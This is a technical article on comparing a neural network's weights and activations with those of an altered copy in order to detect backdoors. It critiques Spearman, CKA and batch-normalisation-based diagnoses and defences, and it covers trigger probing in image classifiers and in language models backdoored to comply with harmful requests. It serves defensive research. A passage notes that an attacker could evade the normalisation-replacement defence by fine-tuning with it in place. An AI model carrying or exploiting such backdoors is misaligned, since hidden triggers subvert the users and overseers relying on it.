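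Kadir and colleagues use "SRC" for rank correlations of both weights and explanation maps, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters for an attack they call Full Disguise, which trains the copy to change its prediction on triggered images while keeping the explanation map the same. If the attack succeeds, the maps therefore have a high rank correlation.

### Large edits and small noise

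Spearman's biggest weakness for comparing weights is that the score barely changes when an attack edits only a few of them. Suppose an attacker raises the lowest of 1,000 weights until it is the highest. Its rank changes by 999, and each of the other 999 weights drops one place. Σd² is 999² + 999 = 999,000, and the score is 0.994. For n weights, the same edit gives 1 − 6/(n + 1), or 0.99998 for the 262,144-weight layer. Making the edited weight a million times larger would not lower the score further. An attack that modifies a handful of dormant neurons, like the one Microsoft researchers demonstrated, could easily go undetected.

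The same jump among the 32 shifts (beta) of a small batch normalisation layer gives a Spearman correlation of 0.82. A layer profile of Spearman scores therefore partly reflects how many numbers each layer holds. Lowering all 32 shifts by 2.5 gives a correlation of exactly 1, even though a change of that size can switch channels off for most images.

Noise causes the opposite problem, a low score when a neuron's weighted sum barely changes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 weights are large, half near 1 and half near −1, and the other 900 lie within a few thousandths of zero. If fine-tuning randomly shuffles the ranks of the 900 small weights among themselves, the expected score is 1 − 900(900² − 1)/(1,000(1,000² − 1)), or 0.27. If the small weights are typically about 0.001 in size and the neuron's inputs are unrelated and of similar size, the weighted sum typically changes by only about 0.4% of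 its usual range.

The table compares Spearman with three other scores. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. The relative difference is the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the weight changes, divided by the norm of the original weights. All rows except the last assume 1,000 weights that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Change to the weights | Spearman | Pearson | Cosine | Relative difference |
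|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest from −3.2 to 3.3, the new highest | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Raise the lowest from −3.2 to 100 | 0.994 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.26 |
| Double every weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Add 1 to every weight | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Cube every weight | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 3.16 |
| Shuffle 900 near-zero weights | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

Only the relative difference registers all six changes, so it is the better measure of how far the weights moved. It does not measure harm, because doubling the weights and biases of the output layer gives a relative difference of 1 but leaves every image's most probable digit the same.

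Spearman correlation is more useful alongside the other measures than alone. If it is low and Pearson correlation is high, small weights probably moved. If it is high and Pearson is low, either a few weights changed enormously or the whole layer stretched without changing the order of its weights.

### Why p-values don't help

Software usually reports a p-value with a Spearman correlation. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero if the two lists were unrelated. With 262,144 independent pairs of weights, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0000003, even though a correlation of 0.01 is too weak to call two layers similar.

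The American Statistical Association notes in *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2016) that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. *Too Big to Fail* surveyed information-systems research with large samples and found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient.

Kadir and colleagues report p-values "well below 0.000001" for the rank correlation between original explanation maps and those produced under their defence. Images in CIFAR-10, one of their two datasets, have 1,024 pixels, and if those pixels were independent, a correlation of about 0.15 would be enough for a p-value of 0.000001. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so a p-value calculated this way overstates the evidence. The median correlations, nearly 1 for two of the three explanation methods, are much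 more informative.

The distances in an RDM are not independent either, since 1,000 inputs give 499,500 distances. Neuroscientists deal with this by shuffling labels. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) shuffled the stimulus labels 1,000 times to see what correlations chance would produce. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compared eight participants, which gives 28 pairs, and shuffled the participants' labels 10,000 times instead of treating the pairs as independent.

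Shuffling gives a sounder p-value, but the null hypothesis is still that the two lists are unrelated. That hypothesis suited Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether two language models had a common ancestor. It is uninformative for a copy known to have started from the original's weights, because rejecting it only confirms that the two are related. A more useful null hypothesis is that the attack changed the layer no more than ordinary fine-tuning would have. Testing it requires several copies fine-tuned on clean data.

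## Comparing weights and comparing activations

Spearman rank correlation and CKA can both compare weights without probe inputs. However, Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA for tables in which each row corresponds to an input. A table of weights has no such rows, so its CKA score means something different from one computed on activations.

### When the rows are filters

The digit classifier's second convolutional layer has 32 filters. Each filter spans 16 channels with a 5-by-5 window, so it has 400 weights. The weights form a table of 32 rows and 400 columns, with one filter per row, and the Gram matrix holds the similarity between every pair of filters. CKA measures whether filters that resembled each other in the original still resemble each other in the copy.

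The rows of the two tables have to correspond. Activation rows do so automatically, because both models get the same images in the same order. With weights, each row must be the same filter in both models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which introduces a method for tracing a language model's ancestry, includes a proof that linear CKA stays the same if the rows of both tables are reordered in the same way. Neurons are the columns of an activation table but the rows of a weight table, so renumbering the neurons in one model can change CKA on weights but not on activations.

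Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Properties of Monolingual BERTs with Typological Classification among Languages*, also object that CKA compares only the similarities between a weight matrix's rows, although both its rows and its columns affect the network's output. Their alternative, biCKA, puts each weight matrix W and its transpose W′ in opposite corners of a larger matrix, fills the rest with zeros and computes CKA on the larger matrices, so that similarities between rows and between columns both count. They used it to compare versions of the language model BERT trained on different languages, and found that languages with similar syntax had similar weights in the middle layers. biCKA still depends on how the neurons are numbered, so it is better suited to comparing a network with an altered copy of itself than to comparing networks trained separately.

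The score for two unrelated layers also depends on the shape of the table. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows and d columns, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports 0.976 for unrelated activations with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, which matches this formula. Random rows with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other and have similar lengths, so both Gram matrices are close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and therefore to each other.

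The 12,800 weights of the digit classifier's second layer can be arranged in a table in several ways. The figures below assume that the weights are independent and normally distributed. The last column gives the score when the copy equals the original plus random noise as large as the weights.

| Layout | Rows | Columns | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, original plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row per filter | 32 | 400 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
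| One row per input channel | 16 | 800 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One row per 5-by-5 window | 512 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| All weights in one column | 12,800 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

Spearman would be about 0 for the unrelated layers and 0.69 for the noisy copy in every layout. A weight CKA of 0.96, by contrast, could come from a layer that has hardly changed or from one that is half noise, depending on the layout. Trained weights are not independent, so their floors will differ from these, but reports of CKA on weights still need to state how the table was arranged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* corrects the problem for activations by using an unbiased estimate of HSIC, which would also work for weights.

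### Where the two comparisons disagree

Reordering neurons is the simplest case. Suppose a hidden layer has four neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Swapping neurons 2 and 3 together with their outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and CKA on the layer's activations is exactly 1. CKA and Spearman correlation on the incoming weights both fall to 0.5. Completely shuffling a layer with 512 neurons, 512 inputs and random weights would give a CKA of about 0.5 and a Spearman correlation of about 0 on the weights.

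The same shuffle reorders the columns of the next layer's weights instead of the rows, so their CKA stays at 1 while their Spearman correlation falls. A layer-by-layer plot of weight CKA would therefore show a large change in the shuffled layer and none in the next, although the two reorderings cancel out.

One remedy is to align the neurons first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which compares networks trained from different random seeds, gives each hidden neuron a signature made of its incoming and outgoing weights. It then reorders each network's neurons so that their signatures match an average set as closely as possible, and applies the new order to the biases and both sets of weights. A fine-tuned copy doesn't normally need this, but aligning is a sensible precaution if the uploader might have deliberately shuffled the neurons.

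Both kinds of CKA can also miss a change that Spearman detects. Take the same four neurons, and let the first of their two inputs be a trigger pixel that is zero in every clean image. An attacker adds 3 to each neuron's weight on that pixel, which gives (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). When the pixel is on and the other input is zero, all four neurons now fire, where only one did before. Centring removes the shift because it is the same in every row, so the weight CKA is exactly 1. The activation CKA on clean images is also 1, because the changed weights multiply zero and the activations stay the same. Spearman correlation between the original and altered weights is 0.47.

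Mirroring every 5-by-5 filter from left to right leaves weight CKA at 1, even though each filter then detects the mirror image of its old pattern. Mirroring reorders the columns of the table in the same way for every filter, so the similarities between filters don't change. Spearman falls to about 0.2 if the weights within a filter are unrelated, because only the middle column of each filter keeps its place.

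Most disagreements between weight and activation scores are more ordinary than these. An edit lowers the weight score only in the layer that contains it, even when the activations of every later layer change. This is an advantage when the goal is to find which layers' weights changed. Finding out how the edit affects the network's processing of an image still requires running the image through the network.

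### A single column of numbers

In batch normalisation, gamma and beta each have one number per channel, so each forms a table with a single column. Let x be the original's column and y the copy's, both with their averages subtracted. Each matrix product in the neuron form of linear CKA is then a single number:

CKA = (y′x)² / (x′x × y′y) = r²

Here r is the Pearson correlation, defined as y′x / √(x′x × y′y). He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, state this result and point out that CKA therefore treats positive and negative correlations alike. The table shows an example with five channels whose beta values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

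| Beta in the copy | Pearson | CKA | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2.5, −2, −1.5, −1 (subtract 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 (reverse) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5, −1, 0, 0.5, 1 (swap the first two) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 10 (enlarge the last) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1 |

Neither measure detects the first change. If the normalised values follow a normal distribution and gamma is 1, that change reduces how often the middle channel is above zero from 50% of the time to 2.3%.

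In the second row, the first channel goes from firing 16% of the time to 84%, and the last does the opposite. CKA is still 1 because the values are evenly spaced. Reversing the order of 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives a CKA of 0.41, while Spearman is −1 in both cases. Changing the sign of every value gives a CKA of 1 however the values are spaced.

The two scores are on different scales, as the third row shows. CKA squares the correlation, so when a layer profile plots CKA and Spearman on one axis, CKA will tend to fall further at the normalisation layers even when the two measures agree.

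The chance level of CKA also differs between filters and normalisation parameters such as beta. Two unrelated columns of n values have an average CKA of 1/(n − 1), or about 0.03 for 32 channels. Two unrelated tables of 32 filters, with one filter per row, would score 0.93. If an attack replaced both the filters and the beta values with random numbers, the filters could therefore look nearly intact in a CKA profile while the beta values looked ruined.

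Another problem with gamma is that its values may be bunched together, since networks usually start training with every gamma at 1. Suppose 32 trained values still differ from 1 by only about 0.02, and fine-tuning moves each by a random 0.02. CKA then falls to about 0.5 and Spearman to about 0.7, even though each channel's scale has typically changed by only 2%. Cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the average, would be 0.9998.

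He et al. use the one-column version to identify which family a language model belongs to, a purpose that suits it better. They estimate how many directions one weight matrix in each layer effectively uses. They then average these estimates within eight groups of layers, ordered by depth, and compare the resulting eight numbers for two models using linear CKA. The method needs no prompts. The estimates come from the matrix's singular values (how strongly it stretches its inputs along its main directions), which reordering the neurons doesn't change.

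The nine pairs of related models in the main test all scored at least 0.97, and the fourteen unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. But the scores are a poor measure of how much a model changed. Qwen2.5-7B and a version with half its weights pruned scored 1.0000. The instruction-tuned model scored 0.911 when rounded to 8 bits and 0.926 when rounded to 4 bits, although 8-bit rounding normally keeps the weights closer to their original values.

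### Four numbers with two effects

Comparing gamma or beta separately has another drawback, which no choice of similarity score can fix. If z is a value entering a channel, m the running mean and s the running spread, then batch normalisation in a finished network outputs

(γ/s) × z + (β − γm/s)

This is a straight line, so the four stored numbers affect the output only through its slope, γ/s, and its intercept, β − γm/s. The example channel from the introduction to batch normalisation had a mean of 4, a spread of 2, a gamma of 1.5 and a beta of 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of −2.5. If fine-tuning raised the mean to 6 and beta to 2, the slope and intercept would stay the same, and so would the output for every input. Comparing beta values would show a change that had no effect on the network.

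The filters before the normalisation can also change without affecting its output. Multiplying one filter's weights by ten multiplies the values it produces by ten, but once the running mean and spread have adjusted, the normalised output returns to what it was, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. In a table of 32 random filters with 400 weights each, scaling one filter this way lowers the weight CKA to about 0.23. The Spearman correlation barely changes, because the other 31 filters keep the same values.

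For this reason, it is better to compare each channel's slope and intercept than its gamma and beta. One can also multiply each filter by its channel's slope, which merges the filter and the normalisation into a single set of weights and biases. Two copies of the network that differ only in how they divide the same calculation between the filter and the normalisation would then match.

### Thirty-six attacked classifiers

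Kadir and colleagues applied both scores to the weights of classifiers with backdoors that can manipulate explanation maps as well as predictions. They replicated three attacks that Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger introduced in 2023 in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*. All three fine-tune a trained classifier. When an image contains the trigger, one attack changes only the explanation map, another changes both the map and the prediction, and the third, Full Disguise, changes only the prediction.

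An attacker normally has to tune such a backdoor to a particular explanation method. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, found that a model trained to produce misleading explanations with one method usually doesn't do so with another unless the two methods are closely related. A study of several methods therefore needs many attacked models. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked models with their originals. They mostly used a small ResNet, with VGG13, an older and simpler design, as a check.

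The comparison covered three settings. In the first, the attack could change everything, including batch normalisation's gamma and beta. In the second, gamma and beta were frozen at their original values, so the attack could change only the core weights (those of the convolutional and fully connected layers). In the third, the networks had no batch normalisation.

Kadir and colleagues interpret the two scores as showing that, in the first setting, the core weights stayed close to the original's and the attack mainly changed gamma and beta. In the second setting, gamma and beta couldn't change, and the core weights changed instead. The core weights also changed in the third setting. They infer that the attack changes the normalisation parameters when they are free to change, and that this protects the core weights from change.

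The idea is plausible because training changes whichever numbers reduce the error fastest. Those could well include gamma and beta, since small changes to either can have large effects.

### Do gamma and beta host the attack?

The best evidence for the inference is the contrast between the first two settings, which compares the same convolutional layers in the same kind of network, using the same score. CKA would give unrelated filters the same score in both settings, so the layout of the weights can't easily explain why the core weights changed more when gamma and beta were frozen. The third setting is a weaker comparison because it uses a different original network, built without batch normalisation, whose weights are probably on a different scale.

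The contrast within the first setting, between intact core weights and altered normalisation parameters, is much less convincing. Kadir and colleagues don't say how they arranged the convolutional weights before computing CKA. If they put one filter in each row, CKA would be close to 1 for almost any two sets of filters, while for gamma and beta it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Spearman correlation doesn't have this bias towards 1, so its agreement with CKA gives the contrast some support. But Spearman has the problem with bunched values, and it is noisier for short lists. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 32 values is typically about 0.18 away from zero, compared with 0.009 for lists of 12,800 values.

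They also report no benign control, so they can't rule out that any fine-tuning would produce the same pattern. This is a real possibility because gamma and beta adapt to new training data whether or not the data contain a trigger.

The paper describes its scores as measuring functional similarity, but they don't depend on any input. A network's function is how it maps images to outputs. The examples above show that two networks can have different weights but compute the same function, and can compute different functions even when their weight CKA is 1. "Parameter similarity" would be a more accurate term.

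Freezing gamma and beta may also leave part of the normalisation layer free to change. In most software, the running mean and spread keep updating during fine-tuning, and they affect the same slope and intercept as gamma and beta. They follow the data rather than the attacker's objective, so they give an attacker less flexibility.

The attacks also succeeded without trainable batch normalisation, so this kind of backdoor does not require changes to the normalisation parameters. At most, the change tends to occur in those parameters when they are trainable. A reviewer who checked only gamma and beta would miss the backdoor if the attacker had frozen them.

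### Removing the parameters at test time

Kadir and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a defence, which replaces each batch normalisation layer in the attacked model with one that normalises every channel but has no gamma or beta. The defence works without retraining and, unlike the comparison of weights, without the original model. They report that it cuts the attack success rate by about 99% and the mean squared error between the original and defended explanation maps by about 91%.

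These are averages over the three attacks. The results were weaker for explanation maps made from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. One likely reason is that a plain gradient passes back through every layer of the network, so replacing all the normalisation layers alters it many times. GradCAM, another common explanation method, relies heavily on the activations of one chosen layer, so it may be less affected by the replacement.

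The defence replaces every normalisation layer, which discards the running mean and variance as well as gamma and beta. The experiment can't separate the effects of dropping each pair, so the defence's success doesn't independently confirm that gamma and beta carried the attack.

There is good evidence that the averages alone could be enough. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) defended ResNet-18 classifiers by adjusting only the running means and spreads, without changing gamma, beta or any other trained weights. They tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger, as in the attacks by Gu and colleagues, and averaged the results over five attacked models.

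| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95.7% | 1.4% |
| Triggered images given their true class | 4.0% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.2% | 90.3% |

Their method works because the trigger shifts the activations of many different images in a similar direction. They use an existing detector to estimate the trigger, then add the estimate to clean images. They then adjust each layer's mean and spread until the triggered activations are distributed like the clean ones. For a simplified two-class network, they prove that the closer the two distributions are, the more triggered inputs the network classifies correctly. The method changes fewer than 10,000 numbers in a network with about 11 million trainable parameters.

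A normalisation layer without stored averages could have a similar effect without an estimate of the trigger. Suppose a channel's values average 4 on clean images and the trigger raises all of them by 3. A layer that subtracts a stored mean of 4 passes the extra 3 on to the next layer. A layer that computes the mean from the triggered image subtracts 7, which removes the shift. This explanation doesn't require gamma or beta to have changed.

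Li and colleagues' result doesn't show that the backdoor was in the means and spreads either. The four numbers act only through a slope and an intercept, so changing the mean has the same effect as changing beta, and either can cancel a signal that came from the filters. The six other defences in their comparison change trainable parameters, and they cut the success rate of the same attack to between 0.9% and 14.5%. If stopping an attack by changing certain numbers proved that the backdoor was stored in them, it would have to be in several places at once.

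The replacement layer seems to do something more specific than general damage, because Noppel's experiments suggest that the attacks don't break under just any disturbance. Adding random noise to the images lowered accuracy on clean images from a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate didn't fall until about 2.5. This evidence is indirect, since noise in the images isn't the same as a change inside the network.

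I think the defence supports a weaker claim than the diagnosis. It shows that the attacks depend on normalisation with stored values, which is useful for stopping them. Whether the attack changed gamma and beta, the normalisation layers' slopes and intercepts, is a separate question, which a transplant would test more directly. One could copy the original network's slopes and intercepts into the attacked network and see whether the trigger stops working, then copy the attacked network's into the original and see whether the trigger starts working there. The second test matters more, because success would mean that the normalisation layers were enough to carry the backdoor without the altered core weights. Clean accuracy would need checking in both cases, since a mismatch between filters and normalisation can break a network for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

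The defence may also be easier to evade than its results suggest. Noppel, one of the researchers who devised the attacks, notes that the defence changes the model's architecture and that nobody has established whether it works against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could fine-tune the model with the replacement layers already in place, so that the backdoor never relies on gamma, beta or the stored averages. The attacks that succeeded without trainable batch normalisation suggest this wouldn't be difficult.

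## The choice of inputs

A CKA score on activations depends on the probe inputs as well as on the two models being compared. An original model and its altered copy can score 1 on one set of inputs and about 0.1 on another.

### One triggered input

Suppose the original model and the copy both map four clean inputs to (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so CKA on these inputs is 1. A fifth input contains the trigger. The original, which has never learned the trigger, maps this input to (0, 0), while the copy maps it to (5, 0).

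The original's columns still average zero. In the copy, neuron 1 now averages 1, and centring turns the copy's five rows into (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (4, 0). Y′X and X′X both have 2 and 2 on their diagonals, and Y′Y has 22 and 2. All the other entries are zero, so CKA is 8/(√8 × √488), or about 0.13.

A test on only the clean inputs would miss the change in this layer, and a million more clean inputs wouldn't help if none of them set off the backdoor. Four of the five inputs are exactly where they were, but someone who saw only the 0.13 might conclude that the attack had transformed the whole layer.

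### The subset-translation theorem

Davari and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take a layer's centred activations X and make a second version in which a subset S of the inputs stays where it is, while all the other inputs move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the two versions approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that did not move, and ‖mean of S‖² is the squared length of their average activation in X. The mean of ‖x‖² is the average squared length of the activations over all inputs. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. It estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses. PR is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

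For example, if the first of the four clean inputs moves further and further to the right, three quarters of the inputs stay put, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 3. The average of those three inputs is (−1/3, 0), which has a squared length of 1/9. The four clean inputs have a mean squared length of 1 and a participation ratio of 2, so the limit is 3 × 1/9 × √2, or 0.47. Moving the input only as far as (4, 0) gave 0.69 in the earlier table.

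If 99% of the inputs stay put, the first factor equals 99, but the score isn't necessarily high. X is centred, so the averages of the two groups cancel when weighted by group size, and the average of such a large group is close to zero. Davari and colleagues show that the formula gives the same answer with the two groups swapped. If 1% of the inputs move, the first factor with the groups swapped is about 0.01, and it is multiplied by the squared length of the moved inputs' original average.

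Their proof also contains a form that is easier to interpret:

ρ(1 − ρ) × ‖difference between the two groups' means in X‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

Once the moved inputs are far enough away, almost all the variation in the copy is between moved and unmoved inputs. CKA then measures only how strongly the original separated those two groups. An original model should separate triggered inputs from clean ones only slightly, by detecting the odd patch in the image. If the triggered inputs move far in the copy, CKA will therefore approach zero whatever their share of the probe set. In the five-input example, the limit is exactly zero.

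A shift like this needn't affect the network's output. It has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the shift.

### Tests on cubes and photographs

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a similar cube next to it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. No point moved relative to the others in its own cube, and the cubes stayed separate. CKA still fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA fell too, except when the bandwidth was 0.2 of the median distance, the setting that did badly in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

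They then used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, taking its activations for 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. They moved the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped towards zero, even though a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and the moved activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much further.

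Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, but moved each displaced point in its own random direction. They displaced 2% of the points in a synthetic dataset and in the CIFAR-10 activations of a vision transformer. CKA eventually dropped to nearly zero on both.

The proposed alternative, the Triplet Similarity Index, is the share of triples A, B and C in which the point closer to A, either B or C, is the same in both models. Unrelated layers score about 0.5. When 2% of 1,000 points were moved, the index stayed at about 0.94 regardless of distance, because 94% of triples contain no moved point. Like Spearman correlation between distances, the index would therefore change little if only a few inputs carried the trigger, however far those inputs moved.

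### Do triggered inputs move together?

There is good evidence that triggered images often shift a backdoored network's activations. *UNIT* (2024) compared a clean image classifier with versions backdoored by eleven different attacks. Clean and triggered images produced indistinguishable distributions of activations in the clean model, but triggered images produced much larger activations in the backdoored ones. The comparison covered only the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images, so the shift across the whole layer could be much smaller.

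Triggered inputs don't always end up far from everything else. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. In the middle layers, harmful prompts containing the trigger moved away from other harmful prompts and towards benign prompts.

CKA falls much less when the attack moves triggered harmful prompts to where the layer puts benign ones. Suppose a layer has one neuron, which outputs 1 for benign prompts and −1 for harmful ones. Triggered harmful prompts make up 2% of all the prompts, and the rest are half benign and half harmful. If the attacked copy moves that 2% from −1 to 1, CKA falls only to 0.92, although the model now treats all of them as benign.

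The share of triggered inputs matters as much as how far the trigger moves their activations. The table covers a simplified case in which the original network ignores the trigger and its activations vary equally in ten directions. In the copy, the trigger adds a fixed shift in an eleventh direction, as a group of neurons dedicated to the trigger might. The table gives the size of this shift relative to the root-mean-square distance of clean activations from their average.

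| Triggered share of the probe set | CKA, shift equal to the typical distance | CKA, shift five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.05 |

Every score in a column comes from the same pair of networks. A CKA of 0.26 on "a mixture of clean and poisoned data" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study gives the proportions.

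### Outliers that both models share

Some ordinary inputs are outliers too. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) re-examined the large image classifiers in which many consecutive layers had looked nearly identical. It traced the pattern to a small group of "dominant datapoints", some of which lay orders of magnitude further along the first principal component than the median image. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that had the same design but different random starting weights.

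Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the pattern in all three networks tested, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.

The images that produce the largest activations in the original network would probably also do so in a fine-tuned copy. Triggered outliers lower CKA, but these shared outliers keep it close to 1 even if the copy now responds differently to most other images, so it is worth recalculating the score without them. The images removed should be those with the largest activations in the original, because selecting them by the copy's activations could also remove the triggered images.

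### Separate scores for separate inputs

A sound comparison uses three sets of inputs: clean inputs, the same inputs with the trigger added, and the same inputs with a harmless pattern added that is similar to the trigger in size, position and contrast but played no part in the attack. Both models process all three sets, and each set gets its own CKA score at every layer.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used part of this design for language models. To find the features a backdoor had changed, they gave the original and backdoored models identical triggered prompts. For their detection tests, they used 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and made clean counterparts by deleting only the trigger from each. Any difference between the two sets therefore comes from the trigger rather than the subject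 of the prompts.

The inputs include a harmless pattern because a network can react strongly to an odd image without having a backdoor. When Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the background colour of a dominant image, the activations became even larger. If CKA falls as far with a harmless yellow square as with the trigger, the copy may simply handle unusual patches differently.

However, the harmless pattern shouldn't resemble the trigger too closely. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that backdoored language models responded to many variations of the trigger's wording and position. Measuring the attack success rate on the harmless set as well would show whether the pattern sets off the backdoor.

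The comparison should include clean inputs even when the trigger is known. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors is a password lock, which makes the model refuse to follow instructions unless the prompt contains the password. The password is the trigger and restores normal behaviour, so the attacked model behaves differently from the original on clean prompts, which lack it.

Separate scores can also miss changes, because CKA centres each set of inputs separately. This example uses the same four clean inputs and adds a triggered version of each. The original network places each triggered input exactly where it places the clean one. The table shows the scores for two possible copies of the network.

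| Probe inputs | Trigger adds 5 to neuron 1 | Trigger sets neuron 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four clean | 1 | 1 |
| Four triggered | 1 | 0.71 |
| All eight | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In the first copy, the trigger moves every input by the same amount, so the clean and triggered sets both score 1 and only the mixed set scores lower. In the second copy, the trigger also erases the difference between inputs 1 and 2, which brings the triggered set's score below 1.

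A mixed set with a stated share of each kind of input fills this gap. The distance between the average clean activation and the average triggered one also fills it, and is a simpler measurement that doesn't depend on the share. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the direction of the shift between these averages to describe how a trigger acts inside a backdoored model. Calculating the shift in both models, for both the trigger and the harmless pattern, would show whether fine-tuning had made the copy especially responsive to the trigger.

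Testing a model on triggered inputs requires knowing the trigger, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't. *Lie Detector* (2025) tries to reconstruct the trigger, partly by searching for inputs on which CKA shows a difference between two models. Without a candidate trigger, a high similarity score is evidence only about inputs like the ones tested.

### From one dataset to another

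Even among clean inputs, CKA scores on one dataset only partly predict scores on another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) calculated CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then correlated the model pairs' scores on each dataset with their scores on every other dataset. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

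The ranking of model pairs by similarity was therefore fairly consistent across datasets, but the scores were not. Results on medical images and aircraft photographs differed most from those on the other datasets. So a comparison of two traffic-sign classifiers should use images of traffic signs, and a CKA of 0.9 on those images can't be compared with a CKA of 0.9 on X-rays.

These were different models rather than an original and its copy, so the result probably overstates somewhat how much scores would vary between datasets after fine-tuning. Scores varied least for pairs with very high or very low average similarity, and a lightly fine-tuned copy should be very similar to its original. But even consistent scores across 23 clean datasets would not rule out a backdoor.

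### Which token?

A language model produces a separate set of activations for every token, so a researcher has to decide what each row of the table represents. The table could have one row per token, or one row per prompt, using either a single token's activations or the average over the prompt's tokens.

If activations are read at only one token, its position matters because in most language models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. As *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the first token's activations are independent of the text that follows. Activations read at any token before the trigger therefore can't reveal the backdoor. If every prompt starts with the same marker, the first token's activations are identical across prompts, so centring leaves only zeros and CKA is undefined.

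The last token of the prompt is a safer choice, since everything in the prompt can affect it and the model starts its answer from there. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses this position when comparing language models on reasoning problems.

Averaging over tokens is also common. *CRaSh* (2023) uses an average that weights later tokens more heavily. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared language models with vision models and found that averaging over the generated tokens gave a higher CKA than any single token. But a higher score isn't the goal when looking for a change, and averaging can dilute a local one. If the trigger affects 5 tokens out of 100, the average moves only a twentieth as far as those tokens do.

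*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the cosine similarity of averaged activations also changes with the number of tokens. A harmless phrase should therefore have as many tokens as the trigger.

Using every token as a row avoids dilution but brings back the problem of outliers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few tokens in language models have extreme activations that stay nearly constant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the activations of the first token, a typical example, suddenly become very large at one layer and point in almost the same direction for every input.

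Suppose one token in 100 is an outlier of this kind, ten times further from the average than a typical token, and is in the same place in both models. Suppose the other tokens vary equally in 100 directions. CKA would be about 0.99 even if the two models' activations for the other 99% of tokens were unrelated.

A few token positions with high variance may explain some surprisingly high CKA scores. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reports a CKA of 0.9997 between English and French sentences in the language model Mistral-7B, with tokens matched by position. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found that 5% of token positions held 68.4% of the variance between positions in Mistral-7B, compared with 14% to 16% in two other models.

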